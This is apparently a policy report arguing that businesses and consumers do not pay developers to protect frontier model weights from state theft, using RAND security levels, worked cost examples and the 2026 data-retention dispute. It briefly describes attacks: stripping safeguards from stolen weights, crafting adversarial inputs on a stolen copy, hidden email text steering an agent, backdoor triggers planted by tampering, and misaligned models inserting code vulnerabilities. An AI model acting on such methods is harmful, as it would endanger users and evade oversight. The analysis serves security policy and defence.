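# Why AI customers do not pay to protect model weights from state theft

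## What is state-proof security, and what would count as demand for it?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Customers pay them for access, usually over the internet, while the model stays with the developer or with a cloud company that hosts it. No frontier developer can yet reliably stop the most capable states from stealing its models. Businesses and consumers who pay for AI do not buy protection against such theft. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies do specify and pay for protection of comparable strength for their own systems, so governments might in principle provide the demand that the commercial market lacks.

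### What a thief would take

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a mathematical network and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Those numbers are the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is still the usual reference on the subject. It puts the weights of a frontier model in the range of terabytes. That file is the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

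A thief who has the file avoids nearly all of that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. In 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A top state could supply both. The copy is identical to the original, so its answers are just as good, and because the original stays where it was, the developer's service continues unchanged for every paying customer.

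For some purposes, a stolen copy of a model is better than the developer's service. Developers screen requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, but they can't do this to someone who runs the model on their own machines. Google DeepMind (2025) gives this as a reason to guard weights in particular, since access to them "allows removal of most safeguards". According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could also distribute an unconstrained version at scale. The developer could not recall those copies. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

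### RAND's five security levels

Whether a developer's weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them, so RAND based its security scale on attackers. It sorted attacking operations into five classes by staff, time, money and existing access, then defined a security level (SL) for each class. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reprints the attacker definitions unchanged.

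| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough size of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
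| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure and access built over decades |

The steps from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5 are the largest in money terms, each a hundredfold increase in the budget of the attacking operation. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so a single operation at the SL5 ceiling would have used up to about a quarter of that. Even the strongest states run only a handful of SL5-type operations, but they can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. The budgets also understate a state's capability, because an intelligence agency that already has a stock of unknown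 software flaws pays little extra to use them on one more target.

In this report, "state-proof security" means SL5, which is a weaker guarantee than the phrase suggests. For SL1 to SL4, RAND requires that the system "can likely thwart" the relevant attacker. For SL5, it requires only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of the attacker's operations, so a developer at SL5 could still lose its weights. SL4 would already stop most of what states ordinarily attempt, so a customer might reasonably want SL4 and see no point in paying for more.

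RAND also listed the minimum protections it thought each level would need. A developer has two independent layers of security around the weights at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 further requires protection equivalent to the US government's rules for its most sensitive intelligence, and tight limits on outside suppliers of hardware and software. Except where the model is serving users, the weights must be stored on a network with no connection to the outside world. SL5 also gives security strong priority over availability, so staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in the live service. A commercial customer would notice that last rule, because it might make outages last longer.

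RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the operations SL5 is meant to withstand, in which case no customer could buy state-proof security. RAND takes a position between these two, as does the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group drafting a standard for SL5.

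### What developers defend against now

Developers' published targets stop short of the attackers in the bottom row of the table. In 2025 Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the tier of protection it set for more dangerous models, excluded state programmes aimed at the company. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), a revision that May also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Google said in the same year that its Gemini 2.5 model aligned with SL2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps SL2 as a baseline for dangerous capabilities open to misuse and, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. Anthropic's scope has hardly changed. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026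 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models pass certain danger thresholds, but Anthropic declines to commit to that unilaterally.

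### Features and assurance

These documents mostly describe security features that developers have installed or intend to install, such as encryption, a limit on how much data can leave a network, or a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Assurance is evidence that a feature works under attack. It might come from a skilled team that a developer hires to try to steal the weights, a formal proof about a chip's design, or an outside inspector with enough access to find the gaps.

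A customer who reads Anthropic's August risk report learns which controls protect the model weights but very little about how well they work. According to rud.is, the report lists ten controls, attaches caveats to six of them, and redacts the caveats without identifying the six. Anthropic has a decent reason for the redactions, since the caveats would be useful to an attacker. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at weight theft. It hopes and expects that its current measures will remain sufficient, but adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

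The roadmap also describes a security feature that was prototyped before the controls needed to make it effective. Anthropic built prototype environments to test its main workflows under extreme security, including on air-gapped networks, which are physically cut off from the internet. Most of the effort went into measuring lost productivity, and Anthropic says it did not focus on matching physical security controls. That order is sensible for a research project, but a buyer who paid for "an air-gapped environment" based on this work would get much less than SL5, because a spy with access to the building could steal the weights without using the internet.

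The absence of known thefts is also poor evidence that a developer has strong defences, because the developer may not have noticed a theft. RAND points out that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the public never learns of the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they know about.

### Three signs of demand

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give up for some attribute of a product. Economists prefer to infer it from what buyers do rather than what they say. Many people would say, if asked, that AI companies should keep their models away from hostile states, but they give up nothing by saying so. Three kinds of behavior would count as demand for protecting model weights.

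The first sign of demand would be a price premium. Suppose two developers offer equally good models on the same terms, one at SL2 and the other at SL4 with credible evidence, and the second charges 10 per cent more. Customers who choose the second for its weight security show that they value that security at 10 per cent or more. Real offers also differ in other ways. A government agency may pay extra for a secure enclave, a separate and heavily protected environment for one customer's copy of a model, mainly to hide its own questions and files. Most of that premium may be for something other than protecting the weights.

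Refusing to buy is clearer evidence of demand for security. A buyer who turns down a better or cheaper model because its developer cannot protect the weights gives up something of value, and usually has to explain the decision to colleagues who wanted that model.

The third sign is a contract term. A buyer can make weight security a procurement condition, which a supplier must meet to sell to that buyer. The wording matters, because a clause that requires multi-factor login and encrypted storage only gets the buyer features that many developers already have. The buyer gets assurance from a clause that specifies the attacker, requires an independent test, and allows cancellation if the supplier fails.

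Contracts are also useful evidence because a buyer can sign one before the product exists. Nobody sells SL5 today, so the lack of a premium for it proves little by itself. Fairer tests are whether buyers pay more for levels already on sale, such as SL3 over SL2, and whether any buyer has promised money to a developer that reaches a higher level by some date. If buyers do neither, the fact that nobody sells SL5 is a weak explanation for the missing premium.

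Two kinds of customer demand resemble demand for weight security but should not count as it. Customers often press suppliers to protect their prompts, documents and personal data, but a developer can do that well while protecting its weights badly. Customers may also pay to guard one copy of a model while other copies remain exposed. RAND stresses that a single less secure copy leaves the weights open to theft however well the rest of the system is protected, so a condition that covers only the buyer's enclave does little to stop a state that can attack the developer's main systems instead.

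### Four markets

The same developer sells to very different buyers. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 discussion paper by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease for the Washington think tank CNAS, divides AI revenue among four end markets: enterprise, consumer, government, and the developer's own internal use. Internal use earns money indirectly, for example when a company uses AI to target its advertising better.

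Gertz and Kilcrease argue that customers in these markets demand different levels of AI safety and security. They expect governments and enterprises to be more risk-averse, which may bring their interests closer to those of US national security. In consumer markets, they say, buyers know much less about the product than sellers do, and the price leaves out externalities, the costs that fall on people outside the sale. They worry about internal use because it can happen without customers or governments seeing it.

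The paper bases its argument on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates, and presents it as a view of tendencies. It covers safety and security broadly, including misuse of models and models that behave in unintended ways, which limits what one can conclude about stolen weights. A bank can be very cautious about a model that gives its clients wrong advice and still not care whether a foreign intelligence service has a copy. Risk-averse buyers pay to avoid risks to themselves, so enterprise caution becomes demand for weight security only if theft would hurt the enterprise. Governments differ in at least one respect, because their job includes worrying about what rival states possess. CNAS recommends that governments use their position as customers to send "strong demand signals for safe and secure AI".

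The three signs fit the internal market poorly because buyer and seller are the same company. The closest equivalent to a premium is the slower research a developer accepts in return for tighter security, and Anthropic's prototypes are an attempt to find out how much research would slow. The internal market could become the most important one. In the Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as developers approach fully automated AI research, a frontier model's value will come increasingly from the work it does inside the company rather than from serving customers. Such a developer would have a strong reason of its own to guard the weights, even if no customer asked for it.

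## What does a customer lose if a state copies the model?

Suppose a bank pays a frontier developer for a model that reads its loan files and helps write its software. If an intelligence agency copies the weights, the bank's staff still get the same answers at the same speed, because the developer still has the original. The contract fixes the price, so the bill stays the same. The loan files may be on systems that the agency never entered. The bank won't know about the theft unless the developer notices and announces it.

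The public may never learn of a theft, because skilled intruders often go undiscovered for years. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if the public never finds out, a theft could harm users and national security without directly hurting the company's finances or reputation.

### What the thief does with the copy

A state could reveal its theft by using the copy in public, for instance by renting it to the developer's customers at a lower price. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks this is unlikely, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI, and a state that published the weights would face diplomatic consequences. The developer could show that the copy was its own if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Banerjee admits to writing the list hastily, but the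 argument about resale seems sound. A thief who did sell access would not obviously harm customers, since they would have a second, cheaper source of the same model.

The closest documented parallel to state theft of a model is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which let them develop their own models faster and more cheaply. The agencies describe this as a threat to US technological leadership, but a business paying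 for Claude at the time had no obvious reason to notice it.

### Who bears the harm

Removing the safeguards from a stolen model would be cheap. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, reports in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that the research group he now runs stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. The thief would also escape the policing that a developer does on its own service. In 2026, for example, Anthropic broke up attempts to use Claude for biological weapons and for suspected Russia-linked espionage against Ukraine, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026).

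The people harmed when a state uses a copied model may not be customers of any AI company. In December 2026 US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several US agencies with Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks on many organisations. The hackers reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Whatever model Artex runs on, whether the victims were paying for AI made no difference to them.

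A stolen model could also help a state break encryption. The NSA has warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) notes that an adversary who obtained those discoveries could in theory unlock huge amounts of sensitive Western data, and that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. A state that stole the model behind such a discovery could presumably repeat the discovery, and most of the people whose messages it then read would have no connection to the developer.

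The most damaging theft might be of a model the developer has not released. Banerjee imagines such a model speeding up AI research fivefold. A country that was behind could steal it, use it for its own AI research, and take the lead. CNAS argues that a dominant AI capability could substantially alter the military balance between the United States and its adversaries. Ladish worries that a state willing to steal a model would also be less careful about controlling it, which could endanger people in every country. An unreleased model has no paying customers, so no customer can pay extra to protect it.

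The bank is exposed to all of this, but no more than a company that buys from a different developer or uses no AI at all, so changing supplier would not protect it. Theft of the weights is an externality because the harm spreads over everyone, and neither the bank nor the developer has a reason to include it in the price.

The bank's model is worth as much to the bank after the theft as before, but a fighter jet is worth less to the defence ministry that bought it if another state copies the design. By Ladish's account, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property for its F-35, and China stole many of the plans and built a similar aircraft, which American pilots may one day have to fight.

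### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentives work. A developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, which is realistic, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. SL5 would cost this developer $2 billion a year, or 4 per cent of revenue. If the developer passes the cost on in proportion to each customer's bill, a customer that spends $10 million a year pays $400,000 more.

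SL5 cuts the yearly chance that a top state copies the weights from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Some risk remains because SL5, by definition, allows some top-priority operations to succeed. If a theft happens, the customer loses $200,000, perhaps in staff time and disruption, and society as a whole loses $100 billion. The customer's expected gain from SL5 is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the customer's loss, which is 0.15 × $200,000, or $30,000 a year.

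| | One customer | Society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost of SL5 | $400,000 | $2 billion |
| Loss if a state copies the weights | $200,000 | $100 billion |
| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | 15 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Expected yearly gain | $30,000 | $15 billion |
| Gain per dollar spent | 7.5 cents | $7.50 |

A sensible customer refuses the surcharge, although the benefit to society would be more than seven times the cost. The customer would break even if a theft cost it about $2.7 million ($400,000 ÷ 0.15), which is 27 per cent of its annual bill and 13 times the loss assumed here.

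In this example, the customer would not pay the surcharge however likely theft was. The assumed 20 per cent could easily be too low. Ladish already expected in early 2024 that states had taken weights or other crucial intellectual property from AI companies. In December 2026 people familiar with security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal, though Anthropic objects that RAND made those assessments without access to its internal systems. But even if theft were certain without SL5 and impossible with it, the customer would gain only $200,000 a year from SL5, half the surcharge.

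The table's figures for society depend much more on the assumptions. The $2 billion pays for itself if a theft costs society more than about $13 billion. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much when openly published models are only a few months behind the frontier. If so, the loss might be below $13 billion, but it could also be far above $100 billion. Anthropic warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). That warning covered catastrophic incidents in general, and theft is only one possible cause.

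The cost is just as uncertain. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If that meant a third of the $50 billion, the customer's surcharge would rise to $3.3 million and its break-even loss to about $22 million. Society would spend $16.7 billion a year to gain $15 billion, so the spending would not be worthwhile even for society unless a theft cost more than the assumed $100 billion. Brundage thinks lost speed is a bigger drawback than the spending, because strict access rules slow research and product releases. Customers would therefore get better models later.

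A developer could also pay the $2 billion itself instead of passing it on to customers. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11 per cent of revenue, so a cost of 4 per cent of revenue would take more than a third of that margin.

### Why customers who care still don't pay

Some customers do care what happens to the rest of the world, or expect to be harmed themselves. But they also face the free-rider problem, in which people have little reason to pay for something they can enjoy without paying.

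Suppose that 5,000 identical customers supply all of the developer's revenue and share the whole $100 billion loss equally. Each would lose $20 million from a theft. SL5 would be worth $3 million a year to each customer, for its $400,000 share of the cost, so all of them would vote for a mandatory surcharge. If the surcharge were voluntary, one customer's $400,000 would be a five-thousandth of the security budget. If protection rises in proportion to spending, that payment would lower the chance of theft by 0.003 percentage points, which is worth $600 a year to the customer. Each customer therefore does better by keeping its money and hoping that the others pay.

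Most security products avoid this problem because the seller can limit protection to customers who pay. A developer can encrypt one customer's documents with that customer's own key, but it can't guard the shared weights for only some customers.

Developers face a similar problem, which Ladish calls a "tragedy of the commons". A company that spends heavily on security falls behind those that don't. And if a rival keeps an equally good model at SL2, a state that can't steal the secure developer's model will steal the rival's, and most of the $15 billion gain disappears. A customer who pays for SL5 at one company therefore can't be sure of getting even the public benefit.

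Part of a government's job is to pay for things like this. Spread over about 340 million Americans, the $2 billion comes to roughly $6 each, and the $15 billion gain to roughly $44. Brundage argues that governments should also subsidise research into better security, because companies may not capture all the benefits and so invest less than would be best for society.

All of this rests on the customer's own loss being small. There are at least four ways in which it might not be.

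### Fine-tuned weights that hold the customer's data

Some customers fine-tune a model, meaning they have it trained further on their own examples. This produces either a full new set of weights or a small file of adjustments to the shared ones. Models can memorise parts of their training data. Banerjee warns that if OpenAI trained a model on its internal papers, a thief could extract trade secrets by questioning the stolen copy. The same would apply to a model fine-tuned on a law firm's case files or a drug company's test results.

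Here the customer itself could easily lose more than $2.7 million, so there should be real demand for protection. Brundage lists models trained on very sensitive data among those that will always deserve strong protection. But the customer needs protection only for its own version. If the adjustments are in a separate file, the developer can encrypt that file, or keep the customised model in a secure enclave, and leave the protection of the shared weights unchanged. A state could then copy the shared weights without learning anything about the law firm.

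The firm can also avoid the problem more cheaply by leaving its files out of the training and showing the model the relevant pages with each question, which may work nearly as well. No customer will pay more for secure weights than it would cost to avoid the problem. A weapons manufacturer whose files interest a top state might want SL5 for its one customised copy, but that is a much smaller purchase than SL5 for the whole AI company.

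### One intrusion that reaches weights and records

The thief may also take customer records while stealing the weights. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code from the chipmaker Nvidia along with the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees, as Ladish recounts. States also want records for their own sake. Chinese state hackers took 22 million files from the US government's personnel office, and China could then identify CIA officers posing as diplomats by noticing which diplomats' files were not among them.

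The risk to its own records could change the customer's decision in the example. If half of all thefts of the weights also expose those records, and each exposure costs the customer $5 million, its expected loss from a theft rises from $200,000 to $2.7 million. SL5 is then barely worth the surcharge.

A customer who bought SL5 to protect its records would be buying it for a side effect, and weights and records need partly different defences. Brundage mainly hopes to protect weights by strictly limiting how much data can leave a building, which would make them very hard to remove because they are enormous. A few thousand loan files would easily fit under the same limit. Vetting staff and watching for intruders protect both. So would confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted and sealed off even from the machine's operator while they work on it. But Brundage says today's version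 can't handle models of full commercial size, and nobody has tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers.

Customers can also ask the developer to delete their prompts, which leaves an intruder less to find. They may care enough about this to move their spending. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, along with complaints about model quality and strong competition from OpenAI. A customer who leaves over data retention pushes the developer to change how it handles records, but does nothing to protect the weights. Lapsus$ was also not a state, so a customer worried mainly about groups like it could ask for no more than SL3.

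### Attacks developed on a stolen copy

An attacker with the weights can calculate how each change to an input shifts the model's output. It can then try millions of inputs in private, where the developer can't log the attempts or close the account. Once it finds an input that works, it can use that input against the live service, which runs the same model.

Theft of the weights matters most to customers who use AI agents, which read messages and act on them. A bank's agent might open an email with hidden text that makes it forward files or approve a payment, and the bank would bear the loss. Attackers already try this without the weights, and they would be better at it with them.

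In this case the customer benefits from protecting every copy of the model, because an attacker can learn as much from a copy on a research machine as from the one that serves the bank. Putting the bank's copy in a secure enclave would therefore not help. Of the four cases, only this one gives a customer a selfish reason to want the shared weights kept secret everywhere, which is the purpose of SL5.

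The customer probably still would not pay. If a successful attack cost the bank $20 million, the SL5 surcharge would be worth paying only if each theft brought at least a 13 per cent chance of such an attack, which seems high for one company among thousands. A foreign state would probably save its best attacks for a few targets. The developer also replaces its models every few months, and attacks built on an old copy may not work on the new one. The bank can protect itself more cheaply by requiring a person to approve payments and by limiting what the agent can reach, and those steps help even against attackers who do not have the weights. The free-rider problem applies in full again, because keeping the weights secret protects every customer of the model, including those who refused to pay.

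### Secret tampering

In the last case, a spy alters the weights instead of stealing them, and the customer then relies on a model that someone else has modified. Security engineers call any unauthorized change a breach of integrity, and unauthorized reading, such as copying the file, a breach of confidentiality.

An attacker could also use Banerjee's secret phrase, which a developer could use to recognise its own model. A state could train the model to behave normally until it meets a certain company's name, and then to write software with a hidden flaw. For a bank that lets the model write its code, the loss could be many times $2.7 million. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors of a related risk. Its models write a large and growing share of its code, and misaligned ones could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models. An intruder who controlled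 a few of those models could do the same deliberately.

Of the four, tampering looks like the strongest basis for demand, since the customer bears a large loss directly and can't prevent it by keeping its own data away from the model. But customers can detect tampering even if the weights aren't secret. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the approved weights, and anyone can check that the file in use matches it. Users of openly published models can do this today, even though any state can get a copy. The check takes little compute and catches any change made after the developer approved the file.

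Checking that the finished weights are unaltered does not catch a change made earlier, during training. To rule that out, a developer would have to protect its training data, code and staff against the same top states that SL5 is meant to defend against, including their use of spies among its employees and compromised suppliers. Much of this work is also needed for SL5, so a customer who demands integrity here comes closest to paying for SL5. That demand still would not cover limits on data leaving the building or protection for models the developer never sells. RAND's 2024 report was chiefly about theft, though Faisal describes its scale as also covering tampering. A customer who wanted protection against tampering would have to ask for it specifically.

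### How many customers would have to pay

Customers with this much at stake are probably a minority: banks, defence suppliers, operators of power grids, and companies that let AI write critical software. Suppose they provide a tenth of the developer's revenue, or $5 billion, and everyone else refuses the surcharge. They would then have to cover the whole $2 billion, a surcharge of 40 per cent. A customer with a $10 million bill would pay $4 million extra, and would break even only if a theft would cost it at least about $27 million. Some customers might have that much to lose, but they would still have to prefer SL5 across the developer's whole company to a secure enclave for their own copy of the model, which would cost much less and protect them from most of what they fear.

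## What security do businesses and consumers ask AI companies for?

Before a large company signs a contract for an AI model, its security and legal teams send the supplier a questionnaire, read audit reports and negotiate terms. They can also block the purchase. A business that wanted the weights protected would ask for this during the review.

Most of the security companies ask for concerns their own data. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps*, they want AI suppliers to be open about how long suppliers keep customers' data, whether customers can delete, audit or move it, and who is accountable under the contract. On its sales page for *Claude Enterprise*, Anthropic promises to meet the retention, access and audit policies that "typically block adoption".

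The table lists seven common requests. Its last column compares each with what RAND expects of a developer at SL3 and above. Those expectations include having several independent layers of defence around the weights and keeping few copies of them.

| Request | What it protects | Main threat | Effect on the shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports | The buyer's data, through the supplier's general controls | Ordinary hackers and careless staff | Some help up to about SL2; no test against SL3 to SL5 attackers |
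| Limits on retention and training use | Prompts, files and answers | The developer itself, and later intruders | None |
| Encryption keys held by the customer | Stored records | Intruders in the supplier's storage, and its staff | None |
| Data location | Prompts, files and answers | Foreign courts and governments | Adds copies in more places |
| Confidential computing | Data while the chip works on it | Administrators, and intruders who control the server | Can help with SL4 and SL5 if the developer seals the weights too |
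| Private deployment | Prompts and files | The developer, and other customers on the same machines | Adds copies, some outside the developer's control |
| Indemnities | The buyer's money | Copyright owners who sue | None |

### Audits, data terms and indemnities

For a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm examines a service company's controls. For the stronger version, Type II, the auditors check over several months whether the controls worked as described, for example whether managers closed the accounts of staff who left. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, is its counterpart for managing AI. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025.

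None of these schemes specifies how strong an attacker the company must withstand. A company that wants an ISO 27001 certificate assesses its own risks and decides which ones to accept, so in principle a developer could record theft by one of the most capable states as an accepted risk and still pass. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, usually those behind the product it sells, so an unreleased model on a research cluster may be left out. Auditors mostly check samples of records. RAND recommends having outside teams imitate the relevant attackers and try to steal the weights, which is much more expensive. A clean SOC 2 report does show a buyer that the supplier removes old accounts and fixes known flaws, which stops a lot of ordinary crime.

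Retention limits set how long a developer keeps a customer's prompts and answers, and a training clause bars the developer from training on them. Without that clause, a model could memorise one customer's data and repeat it to another. Retention limits work well even against strong attackers, since a state can't steal a file the developer has deleted. But deletion can't protect weights, which the developer has to keep.

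A customer that holds its own encryption key can cut off access to its stored records by withdrawing the key. The key protects only the stored copy, because the developer's machines have to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it, and an attacker who controls those machines can read it too. The customer's key doesn't cover the weights, which stay under the developer's keys.

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover a customer's costs if someone else sues the customer. Since 2023, the large developers have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over a model's output. An indemnity for weight theft would have little to cover, because nobody is likely to sue a bank over the theft of its supplier's model.

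### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, in which a chip isolates its work even from the machine's operator, also lets a customer check which program is running before sending anything. The customer's software asks the chip for a signed statement identifying the program, a step called attestation. If the statement matches the program the customer approved, the customer releases its key, which only that program can use.

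Of everything business customers request, confidential computing, which runs a program sealed off from the rest of the server, comes closest to what weight security needs. RAND recommends the same technique to protect weights while a model is running. Both uses can run on identical chips, but they differ in who checks the sealed program. If the customer checks it, the customer's prompts stay hidden from the developer and the cloud company. If the developer checks it and sends the weights only to a sealed program, the weights stay hidden from the cloud company's staff and from an intruder who has taken over the server. When a bank pays to protect its prompts, it becomes cheaper for the developer to protect the weights, because the developer will already have bought the hardware and adapted its software to it.

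This helps only partly. Chip makers' guarantees mostly don't cover attackers with physical access. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory connection, to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with these protections. A bank worried about a curious administrator might accept that weakness, but SL5 has to withstand states that can put a spy in the building. The bank's request also applies only to the machines that serve the bank, while the newest and most valuable models may be on research machines that no customer's contract covers.

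### Requests that spread the weights

Two of the seven requests make the weights easier to steal. One is to process data in a particular country. A German insurer, for example, may require the developer to process its prompts in Germany, hoping to keep them away from foreign governments. This protection is only partial, because US law can require an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. To run the model in Germany, the developer has to send the weights there. Each country added this way is another place where a thief could find a copy, whereas RAND recommends that developers keep their copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

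Private deployment sometimes means only reserved machines in a cloud data centre, but it can also mean that the customer runs the model on its own premises. Google began offering its Gemini models for customers' own data centres in 2025, including sites with no internet connection. This protects the customer's files well, because they never leave the building, but the security of the weights then depends on the customer's guards, staff and maintenance contractors.

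Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and the developer then places copies at 20 customer sites, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft. If the sites fail independently, the chance that every copy stays safe for the year is 0.95 × 0.98²⁰, or about 63 per cent. The yearly chance of theft has therefore risen from 5 per cent to about 37 per cent, although each customer site is safer than the developer's own. If sealed chips cut the risk at each customer site to 0.2 per cent, the total falls to about 9 per cent, still almost double the original risk.

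These numbers are invented, and a determined state would look for the weakest site instead of trying them all. But the example shows how a customer's security request can be sensible and still work against SL5. The customer considers the risk to its own files, while other people bear the extra risk to the shared weights.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

In 2026, business customers pushed hard against a change to Anthropic's data retention rules. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers on its two most capable models for 30 days. Under Anthropic's terms, in force from 9 June, the change applied only to organisations that had arranged for zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic did not store their prompts and answers. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic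 kept the results of its automated safety checks and could store content when required by law or to combat misuse.

Anthropic wanted the records so it could catch attackers who spread their work over many requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a campaign against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

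Within a day of Anthropic's data retention rule taking effect, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because retaining customer data broke the privacy rules they work under. In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had expected the decision to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to threaten its business if competitors did not follow. That month, OpenAI previewed a safety system that worked without retention.

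On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule began, Anthropic announced a replacement and gave eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says the company developed the new system with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, law and other fields. The system went into public beta in November. As Pogorelec explains, the customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Software from Anthropic or the cloud company checks them there for patterns across requests. If it finds one, it writes a case for the customer's security team that contains none of the conversation, and no Anthropic employee can read the conversations themselves.

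This is real demand by the tests set out earlier, because customers refused a better product over a security term and Anthropic changed its plans. Customers also got more than a promise, since they hold the keys, set the access rules and keep the audit logs. This shows that they know how to ask for assurance when they want it.

The customers, however, were defending their own data against a measure meant partly to protect other people. They objected even though the measure would have helped them too, since Anthropic says some of the misuse involved login details stolen from customers. Most of them would get an even smaller private benefit from SL5.

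Customers accepted the monitoring once it cost them almost nothing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic charges nothing for the system and has not changed its prices, so customers pay only their cloud provider's storage and transfer fees. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards because its industry needed them. Perhaps customers would also welcome SL5 if the developer paid for it and the service stayed as fast, but their consent, though useful, would not help fund it.

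Much of what customers ask for reflects their legal duties. A bank's lawyers worry about data retention because regulators hold the bank responsible for its clients' information. Banks have no comparable duty to protect a supplier's weights from foreign theft, so their lawyers have little reason to ask for that protection.

### After the October intrusion

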